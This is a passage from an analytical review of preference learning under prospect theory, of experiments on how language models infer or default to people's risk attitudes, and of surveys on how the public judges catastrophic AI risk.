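Tung and colleagues combined preference learning with cumulative prospect theory in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene, the robot could go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or go forward to the left or right. The researchers simulated each of these seven actions 50 times because the pedestrians' movements varied. They defined the true reward by weighting five features of each run: progress towards the goal (0.30), distance from the nearest pedestrian (0.10), smoothness (0.05), how far pedestrians had to change course (−0.20) and collisions (−0.25).

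Simulated users then compared pairs of actions, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. One user followed expected utility with linear utility. The other two followed prospect theory, one with the 1992 medians and one with stronger distortions. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the comparisons. The simpler one assumed that users maximise expected reward, while the other estimated the reward weights together with the parameters of prospect theory.

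| Simulated user | Value exponent | Loss aversion λ | Weight of a 2% chance of the worst loss | Learner with lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1 | 2% | Expected utility |
| 1992 medians | 0.88 | 2.25 | 8% | Prospect theory |
| Strong distortion | 0.80 | 3.00 | 14% | Prospect theory |

(The weights come from Prelec's formula, which Tung and colleagues used with parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated for a different one. The original formula gives about 6% in the second row.)

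Regret here is the difference in value between the actions the user and the learner would choose in new scenes. For the two users with distorted preferences, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. For the user who followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better. The prospect-theory learner could in principle have represented this user as having no distortions, but it had more parameters to estimate from the same data. An assistant with few answers from its user may therefore do better with a simple model, even if that model is probably wrong.

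The main result is not very surprising, because the simulated users followed the same model as the learner that did best. It shows that estimation can work when the model is right, which is useful to know because curvature and weighting easily offset each other, but it doesn't show that the model is right for people. Tung and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave tests with human subjects to future work. If real users depart from prospect theory, both learners have the wrong model, and the theorems on misspecification apply to both.

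The comparison also can't show that the simpler learner's higher regret came from its lack of probability weighting. That learner also lacked curved utility, a reference point and loss aversion, any of which could have raised its regret. A third learner with everything except the weighting function would have isolated that function's effect.

The paper doesn't specify whether the "value" in its definition of regret includes the user's distortions, which matters when the learner acts on the user's behalf. Suppose the robot's owner in the earlier example can avoid the 2% chance of a bump by accepting a 4-second delay. The owner treats the risk as equivalent to 6 seconds and accepts the delay. A learner that copies the owner has zero regret either way. A learner that removes the probability weighting treats the risk as equivalent to 2 seconds and doesn't wait. Its regret is 2 seconds if value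 includes the owner's distortions, but −2 seconds if it doesn't, because the learner does better than the owner by the undistorted reward.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the prospect-theory learner can separate reward weights from risk sensitivity, but they report only regret. Under either measure, regret is relative to the user's own choice, so a learner can reach zero by imitating the user without separating the two. Comparing the learner's estimates with the true weights and parameters, which Tung and colleagues knew, would test the suggestion directly.

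Tung and colleagues motivate their work with rare collisions, but their simulation runs each action 50 times, so the lowest nonzero probability it can represent is 2%. An accident with a true chance of one in a thousand would be missing from about 95% of sets of 50 runs, and in the rest it would appear at least twenty times too likely. The simulated users also took all 50 outcomes of each action into account, which would be hard for people to do. A person who watched only one video of each action would again be comparing two certain outcomes.

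### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

People who rate a chatbot's answers have the same limited view, because they see one answer, not the range the model might have given. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, gave this as their reason for leaving probability weighting out of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training language models. Despite its name, the method doesn't estimate anyone's attitude to risk.

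The method learns from answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of from comparisons. Training increases the value v of each answer, where

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give that answer than it was before this training. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved overall from its starting point. The S-shaped function σ replaces prospect theory's power function, which made training unstable. With σ, as in prospect theory, changes matter less the further they are from the reference point.

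In prospect theory, curvature and loss aversion describe a person, but here they are settings that developers choose to make training work well. β controls the curvature and is usually set to 0.1. Two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones, stand in for loss aversion. Both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. If there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D to between 10 and 15. After adjusting for the numbers of answers, this gives gains up to one and a half times the weight of losses, whereas experiments find that people give losses more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting losses more heavily may work better when avoiding bad answers matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

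Later papers also treat these weights as a way to balance the data. *SLIME* (2026) describes them as hyperparameters for datasets with far more answers of one type than the other. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts the method to robot control and sets the weights using the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.

The borrowed curve does help with training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model with their method instead of a popular one based on comparisons, its score on a school mathematics test rose from 40.0 to 53.5. When they replaced the curve with a straight line, the score was only 42.0. But these scores measure how well the model solves problems, so they are not evidence that the curve describes the people who rated the answers.

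Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone don't reveal how people value answers relative to a reference point. Suppose one reward function scores two answers to the same question at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 6 and 7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both imply a 73% chance that a person will choose the better answer. But if the reference point is 4, both answers are losses under the first function and gains under the second. Labels for single answers could help tell these cases apart, since a person might call both answers undesirable. In their experiments, though, Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels from comparisons, counting every preferred answer as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable.

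## Experiments in which language models choose for people

The methods described so far need someone to pick a formula for the user's preferences and fit it to data. A language model can instead make the next decision directly from a list of the user's past choices or a few sentences about what the user wants. Recent experiments have tested how well this works, and what models choose when they know little about the user.

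### Past choices or written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two kinds of information. They recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 267. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could consult their earlier choices while doing so. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs with a similar structure. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 was given a person's first 13 choices, another was given only the prompt, and each predicted the new choices. The bonus payment could depend on either agent's decisions, so people had a reason to write a useful prompt.

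Two of the 13 pairs were easy, with one option clearly better, and five were hard. The other six tested for Allais-type effects, which are reversals of preference that expected utility rules out, such as the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect.

| What the prediction used | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
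| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility formula fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half a question out of 13. Most of the accuracy came from general knowledge of how people choose, since an agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time.

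An agent that saw only two hard choices, or two from the Allais-type questions, did about as well as one that saw the prompt. Two easy choices helped less, because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

Ellis and Huang say the prompts were weak because preferences are hard to put into words. When Claude wrote a prompt from a person's 13 choices, an agent using that prompt did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long as the human ones. The result depended on which model wrote the prompts. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 gave a match rate of only 71%, but GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's.

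People who violated expected utility more often were harder to predict. Each person could show up to four Allais-type effects in the first part, and three-quarters showed at least one. With each additional effect, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent that used the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent that used choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these effects have more to explain, because someone who weights probabilities has to describe how they do so as well as how they value money.

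Another possible explanation is that a prompt describes how a person would like to choose rather than how they do choose. Suppose someone writes "take the higher average payout" and then gives up $5 of average payout for a sure thing. The prompt scores badly, but it may be closer to what the person would endorse on reflection. The experiment can't distinguish such a prompt from a poorly written one, because it counts only matches with the person's later choices.

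A user's words in the prompt and their past behaviour led Claude to different predictions for 25% of the new choices. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. Whether a user's words or past behaviour count for more therefore depends partly on the model.

Letting users decide which information to provide doesn't solve the problem. Participants chose one of the two agents to act for them, and most chose the one they expected to do better. But excluding ties, only 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly different from guessing.

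### What a good match rate leaves open

The expected-utility formula in the last row of the table leaves out probability weighting, yet it predicted as well as Claude did. Ellis and Huang also fitted cumulative prospect theory and found similar accuracy. Since these three very different ways of using the same 13 answers scored about the same, we can't tell from the score which of them, if any, describes the person correctly.

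Claude and the expected-utility formula were nearly equally accurate overall, but they made different predictions for 20% of the new choices. Each choice had only two options, so one of the two predictions had to be right whenever they differed. Since the overall scores were nearly equal, Claude and the formula must each have been right in about half of those cases.

This is partly because of the questions. Four of the six Allais-type questions involve a single prize, so Ann, whose caution comes from utility, and Ben, whose caution comes from weighting, would answer them identically. The other two add a second prize. One offers a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with a 20% chance of a larger prize, a 75% chance of the sure amount, and a 5% chance of nothing. Ann would take the lottery if the larger prize was more than about 1.6 times the sure amount, and Ben only if it was more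 than about 3.4 times. This question could distinguish them if the larger prize fell between those figures, and some of the hard questions might help too. But each person would still give only a few useful answers, any of which could be a mistake. In the earlier example of likelihood estimation, even forty answers barely distinguished curvature from weighting.

This matters most when a delegate removes probability weighting or faces much smaller probabilities than it has seen before. A better test of whether a model has learned the underlying attitude would use new questions for which the competing accounts predict different choices. Ellis and Huang's new questions mostly resembled the old ones, with small changes to the lotteries and larger stakes in two pairs.

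### From lotteries to real dilemmas

Even a perfect account of how someone chooses between lotteries may not apply to the decisions they want help with. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with 547 people and 54 language models, and kept the 29 models that passed tests of competence and consistency.

Each person answered a 30-item survey, rating from 1 to 7 how likely they were to do things such as move to a city far from their family. They also completed three price lists, which measured their certainty equivalents for 25%, 50% and 75% chances of $10. A tenth of them received a bonus based on these choices. In one experiment, 254 people then described two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. For each dilemma, they compared advice from Grok 4.20, which tends to give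 riskier advice, and GPT 5.6 Terra, which tends to be more cautious. In the other experiment, 293 people wrote advice about other people's dilemmas.

People who said in the survey that they were more willing to take risks were somewhat more likely to prefer the riskier advice. Their lottery choices didn't predict this preference. Neither measure predicted how risky people's advice to others was.

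The survey predicted ratings only weakly. A person one standard deviation above the average on the survey rated the riskier advice about 0.12 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2, and the survey explained only 1.7% of the variation in ratings. The corresponding estimate for lotteries was about −0.03, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.08. This interval overlaps with the survey's, so the experiment is weak evidence that surveys predict better than lotteries. It is stronger evidence that an assistant can learn very little from a short set of lotteries about what advice someone wants.

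The lottery score also omits the information most useful for detecting probability distortion, because Fish and colleagues averaged how far each person's certainty equivalents were above or below the lotteries' average payouts. For example, someone with linear utility, no optimism or pessimism, and the average likelihood sensitivity from the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues would value the three lotteries at about $3.20, $5.00 and $6.80, against average payouts of $2.50, $5.00 and $7.50. The differences cancel, so this person gets the same score as they would if they didn't distort probabilities. A model that estimated utility and probability weighting separately might predict people's preferences about advice better, but the experiment didn't test one.

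There are reasons to doubt that it would do much better. Someone considering a new career isn't told the chance of success, and most of what is at stake isn't money. Choices between lotteries can reveal how a person weights a known probability and values a cash prize, but not how likely the person thinks they are to succeed or how bad it would be to fail in front of their family. An assistant would need to know both to give advice.

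Surveys include some of this, which may be why they seem to predict behavior better outside the laboratory. But someone who says they would never go skydiving may be afraid of heights, may think accidents are common, or may give a lot of weight to a tiny chance of death, and an assistant can't tell from the answer which part of it is a mistaken belief. An assistant that has estimated a user's attitude from lotteries should check the estimate with questions about the kind of decision it is going to make.

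### The model's own attitude as a default

When a user hasn't said how much risk to take, an assistant still has to choose, so it uses a default, the attitude to risk that the model shows without instructions. Ellis and Huang's agent with no information about the person relied on such a default.

Fish and colleagues found that most models often treated a choice involving $10 as a mathematics problem and picked the option with the higher average payout. They became cautious when the prizes were $1,000 or more. Across five such lotteries, the 29 models valued the gambles on average 32% below their average payouts, ranging from 5% below for Grok 4.3 to 51% below for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the models chose between $30,000 for sure and a 1% chance of $10 million, which pays $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure payment.

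In the example of the share in the friend's company, the $7,000 offer is more than the share's average payout of $5,000, so a model that values gambles below their average payout will sell. With the 1992 median parameters, selling is the wrong decision if the woman's probability weighting counts as part of what she wants. The sale would reflect the model's own risk aversion, and she might never find that out.

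A model's default attitude to risk also can't be summarised in one number. Most Claude models were among the more willing to take risks in the survey but among the more cautious in the large lotteries. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey answers may reflect openness to experience and the lottery choices caution about money. Survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, which they hadn't done for people. Lottery choices didn't predict how risky the advice was for either models or people.

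Models might adapt to the person asking, for example by picking up hints in how that person describes the dilemma. Fish and colleagues looked for this in 44,196 answers to the 254 people's dilemmas. The model's own survey score predicted whether it recommended the riskier option, but the user's score had no detectable effect. Any adaptation was small, but this doesn't show that models ignore their users. When the user's score was one standard deviation higher, risky recommendations were about 2 percentage points more common. That difference is at least as large as the corresponding figure for models, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

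Defaults can also change with the wording of the question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, describing each only by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For models whose internal scores are public, Buchanan and Foster read the strength of the preference directly from the scores for the two letters. For the others, they asked the same questions many times. They then fitted the formula

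V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with values of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114.

To illustrate that range, suppose a cautious portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one has 12% and 30%. The bold portfolio scores higher on the formula when β is below about 0.0066, so the least risk-averse of the twelve models would choose it and the most risk-averse would choose the cautious one. Buchanan and Foster also reworded the question while keeping the portfolios in their study the same. The table shows how three models' estimates changed and which of the two example portfolios each estimate implies the model would choose.

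| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091, cautious | 0.0002, bold | 0.0058, bold |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114, cautious | 0.0043, bold | 0.0043, bold |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045, bold | 0.0044, bold | 0.0050, bold |

Presenting the same information as a compact list made the Llama model almost indifferent to risk, while Gemma 4 hardly changed. So a developer can't assume that a default measured with one prompt will hold in a product that uses a different prompt.

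The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Buchanan and Foster swapped the positions of two portfolios and checked whether seven models chose the same portfolio again or the same position. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the models always chose the same portfolio. Position determined the choice in 14% of cases when there was a trade-off, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. An assistant that makes many close decisions might appear to have a stable risk attitude when it is often just picking the first option.

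These experiments used small or older models without reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the small models reason before answering, the bias towards one position became stronger in all four. However, Fish and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent risk preferences, so the instability may be less serious in the best current models. The portfolio task gave averages and standard deviations but didn't state probabilities, so it can't show whether a model's caution comes from something like utility curvature or something like probability weighting.

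### Guessing an attitude from a description of the person

A developer could replace the default with a guess based on who the user is. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3 (8B) and OLMo 2 (7B), on 400 invented people, each with a short biography that included details such as age, job and interests. Half were men and half women, with equal numbers in four age groups between 20 and 60.

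The models first classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They then divided $10 between a share fund and a government bond on the person's behalf. Finally, they answered price lists for lotteries as if they were that person, and Liu and colleagues fitted the parameters of prospect theory to the answers. The table shows some of the results for the Llama model.

| Task | Men | Women |
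|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% |
| Average amount in the share fund | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| Fitted exponent for gains | 1.218 | 1.219 |
| Fitted loss aversion λ | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The results of the first two tasks point in the same direction as earlier research, which found that women and older people tend to be more averse to risk. But they don't show that a model can infer an individual's attitude, because the people were fictional and there were no real choices to check the answers against. Calling nearly every woman risk-averse treats a difference between averages as a rule about individuals, and an assistant that followed this rule would serve many women badly.

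In the lotteries, the differences between men and women almost disappeared. The same happened with age and with the other model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may not be able to bring personal details into complicated economic decisions. The format may also have contributed, since the example prompt included the lottery's average payout, which may have encouraged the models to calculate their answers. OLMo's fitted parameters were all close to 1, as they would be if it had done so. The parameters are hard to interpret, because the published formula compares a value in units of utility with a certainty equivalent in dollars, but the similar figures do suggest that each model gave much the same answers for everyone.

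Liu and colleagues tried to correct this with training. They paired each biography with one statement that fitted the person's supposed attitude and one that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the first. In the later conference version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that this kind of training improved the parameters related to losses. But in the original version, the supposed attitudes came from the classification task in the table, so the training made a model more consistent with its own stereotypes, not necessarily closer to a real user.

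Telling a language model what someone values doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested language models given 24 profiles with different priorities about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. Preferences estimated from standard questions didn't consistently predict how the language models behaved in three games that set these priorities against each other. A behavioural model fitted to one game predicted behaviour in the others better. These were social preferences rather than attitudes to risk, but the result is another reason to test an assistant on decisions like the ones it will make.

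Instructions can move a model's attitude to risk roughly in the right direction. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. Matching a specific utility function was harder, and putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not make the models better at predicting what a person with that function would choose. Ellis and Huang's agent improved after only two examples, probably in part because it used a much more capable model.

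Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, worked better in both studies that tried it on lotteries or portfolios. Wang and colleagues tried two training methods, and models trained with the more effective one made the target choice in about 85% to 98% of new lottery pairs. Buchanan and Foster trained the Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.0046 afterwards. A developer who already knows a user's attitude to financial risk can therefore train a model to match it quite precisely. None of the targets included probability weighting, so these results don't show whether the same training could reproduce it.

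The new attitude also didn't carry over equally to other kinds of risk. When Wang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models a survey like the one Fish and colleagues used, their answers about financial risks changed much more than their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. An assistant trained on its user's lottery choices might therefore invest as the user would but still give medical advice as cautiously or boldly as it did before.

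## Surveys of how people judge the risks of AI

Researchers can rarely check predictions about how people respond to catastrophic AI risks against their later choices, as they can with lotteries, because few people ever get to accept or refuse such a risk. There is also no agreed probability to compare people's beliefs with. In the deductible study, claims records showed how often accidents happen, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether any published estimate has a sound basis. Most of the evidence about which AI risks people would accept therefore comes from surveys. An AI system learning from these surveys would need estimates of how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much weight they give to that likelihood, and how bad they think the catastrophe would be.

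### Stated beliefs about extinction

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the survey, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% called extinction likely without listing AI, about 2% both called it likely and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who called extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

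These voters may not really believe that extinction is likely, or they may give little weight to an event that seems remote. They may also think no politician can do anything about it. A question about political priorities can't distinguish these explanations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found something similar when it tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme at mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective.

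Surveys that ask for a number get more precise answers, though not necessarily more accurate ones. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the population. The average was 26%, but the median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the average, so a developer who used 26% as the typical belief would overestimate most people's answers.

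Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities asked about the same outcome using a verbal scale, and 66% of people chose "not at all likely". If both results are right, either many people regard a chance of several percent as "not at all likely", or being asked for a percentage raised their answers. A real change of mind is less plausible, because the share of people who worried about AI only a little or not at all hardly changed between the surveys (71% and 68%).

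*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports much higher estimates from people who attended a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5%.

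People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most, so these figures are weak evidence about the public. The change in their answers within about an hour is more informative. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But if the change was genuine, their answers to a survey about which AI risks they would accept could also have changed, even though they probably valued human survival just as much after the talk as before.

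Many polls ask about concern instead of probability. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone can be very concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be terrible. News reports blur the difference further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams described a similar figure as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) described the results of a Politico poll as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

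Concern doesn't follow the rules of probability either. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. But when YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were concerned, a smaller share than for several specific causes, including AI. This resembles the options traders' judgments, in which the parts of an event seemed more likely than the whole.

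Politics may also affect the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed (45% and 44%). The two groups may have drawn different conclusions about the probability, or some people may be using the question to express their opinion of AI companies.

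### How question format changes tiny probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of question format. In 2022, it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts estimated the risks facing humanity. As Williams and the institute describe, it also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, who first gave their estimates as percentages.

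In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to estimate the chance of each risk by filling in X in "1 in X".

| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
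|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. This difference, a factor of about eight, is much smaller than the factor of 600,000 by which the format changed the answer.

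The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples people saw, so it can't show which change mattered more. People who write percentages may think mainly of whole numbers, and a list that mentions lightning deaths may suggest that an unlikely event should get a tiny number. Many people probably thought extinction was very unlikely but had no number in mind, so they gave one that the question suggested.

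The institute didn't try the second format on the forecasters. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the institute's employees expected superforecasters to be less susceptible because they are more used to reasoning about probabilities, but nobody knows how much less. The superforecasters' track record doesn't show whose estimate to trust, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

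Some survey formats can't record a tiny probability. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", and counted everyone who chose it as believing the chance was 2.5%. If someone thought the chance was 1 in 30 million, the average would have included a figure 750,000 times too high.

This is a serious problem for measuring probability weighting, because in the two-stage model the weighting function applies to the judged probability. Suppose a person's choices imply that AI-caused extinction has a decision weight of 0.17%. An analyst who had asked for a percentage and recorded 2% would conclude that the person gives the risk less than a tenth of the weight it should have, while an analyst who had recorded 1 in 30 million would conclude that the person overweights it by a factor of about 50,000. Prelec's function at α = 0.65 gives a 1 in 30 million chance the same 0.17%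 weight, so the second analyst might take the result as confirmation of the theory.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In a 2024 survey, they instead asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the 5% median from 2023, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. An open question avoids suggesting a number, but the answer combines how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be and how easily it comes to mind.

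### Three reasons for the same refusal

Suppose a government asks citizens whether to allow a powerful new AI system. Its benefits are certain and have a value of 1. Suppose also, unrealistically, that good evidence puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. A citizen refuses if the catastrophe's decision weight times its severity is more than 1. Eva, Farid and Grace all refuse.

| | Eva | Farid | Grace |
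|---|---|---|---|
| Judged probability | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Decision weight | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Severity, as a multiple of the benefits | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Weighted loss | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted loss after accepting the evidence for 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with probability weighting removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Eva thinks the catastrophe is more likely than it is. Farid has the right probability but gives it the weight implied by the 1992 curve for losses. Grace doesn't distort the probability, but considers the catastrophe four times as bad as the others do. Good evidence would change Eva's answer. Farid's would change only if someone removed his probability weighting, and Grace's wouldn't change in either case.

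Their refusals don't show any of this, just as insurance choices don't show whether a household overweights a risk or overestimates it. Offering larger benefits doesn't distinguish them either, since all three would accept once the benefits more than doubled. Asking for their judged probabilities would identify Eva, but only if the question format elicited her real belief.

A survey could tell Farid and Grace apart by varying the stated probability of catastrophe. If it were 50%, Farid would give it a weight of about 0.45 and accept if the benefits were 23 times as large, while Grace would require benefits 100 times as large. But this assumes that the researcher already knows how much people value larger benefits. If the survey has to estimate that too, some questions would need a second harm, just as telling Ann and Ben apart required a second prize. For example, a question could combine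 a small chance of catastrophe with a larger chance of a serious but limited accident.

### Trading benefits against catastrophe

Researchers have asked about trade-offs directly in a few recent surveys. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% of 933 Australians surveyed supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

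Because these questions state the probabilities, we can calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem to someone who gives these answers. In the table, we assume that each year of delay is equally bad and that the benefits in the second question are certain.

| Answer | Expected utility | 1992 curve for losses | Prelec (α = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the ten-year delay | As bad as 220 years of delay or more | 120 years or more | 130 years or more |
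| Refuses the 1% risk | Over 100 times the value of the benefits | Over 25 times | Over 15 times |

Probability weighting roughly halves the estimate from the first question and reduces the estimate from the second to a quarter or less. The survey gives only limits on the severity and doesn't show which column applies to its respondents. Learning how people weight probabilities would require more questions at other probabilities.

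Respondents may also have ignored the stated figures. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so some may have read "1%" and assumed that the true risk was higher. Others may object on principle to risking everyone's lives, whatever the odds. Some people may also not see a delay as a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Anyone who thinks this may welcome a ten-year delay even if it does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so we cannot infer from their support how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

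Other polls leave the trade-off vague. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slow development, but it didn't specify how much slower development would be or how much safer AI would become. Given four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A preference for slowing down could come from any combination of belief, weighting and value.

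*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer to separating these components, although it concerns AI for legal tasks rather than catastrophes. Its respondents read a scenario and rated on five-point scales how plausible it was, how severe the risks were and how many people they would affect. The study then used a regression to examine what predicted whether people accepted the risks. Collecting beliefs and values separately helps, but a rating of 4 for plausibility doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so a weighting function can't be estimated from these data.

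None of these surveys estimates utility and probability weighting together, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for catastrophic risks from AI. An AI system therefore has no measured weighting function for these risks and would have to use one estimated from lottery experiments.

Comparisons with other technologies don't fill the gap, because the risk people tolerate depends on what they get in return. A seriously ill patient may reasonably agree to an operation with a 10% chance of death, though hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. In the Australian survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. UQ News (2026) reports that experts gave 5 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards, and quotes Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, who points out that such risks would be considered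 intolerable in aviation and nuclear power. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also compares AI with planes, drugs and reactors.

### Personal death and human extinction

A patient who accepts a risk of death is risking only one life. Their willingness to do so may be a poor guide to whether they would accept the same probability of death for everyone, even if an AI system had measured their attitude to personal risk perfectly.

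Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain one reason with a simple model. Each year, a person faces a chance m of dying individually and a chance M that humanity goes extinct. Someone who cares only about their own life multiplies the value of consumption t years from now by the chance of being alive to enjoy it:

(1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ

The two risks enter the formula in the same way, so this person doesn't care which of them is larger. But someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family whose births balance its deaths, multiplies it by

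(1 − M)ᵗ

For a person who cares about their descendants, the risk of individual death does not reduce the value of future consumption, because other family members live on, whereas extinction leaves no one. A 1% yearly risk of extinction reduces the value of consumption 50 years away by about 39% for both this person and a selfish one. A 1% yearly risk of individual death has the same effect for the selfish person but none for the person who cares about descendants.

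*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) concludes that people may be more willing to accept a risk of their own death than humanity is to accept a risk of extinction. The argument is theoretical, with no survey to test it, and it depends on how much people care about future generations. But it gives an AI system a reason not to infer that someone who rides a motorcycle or has a dangerous job would accept a similar risk for humanity.

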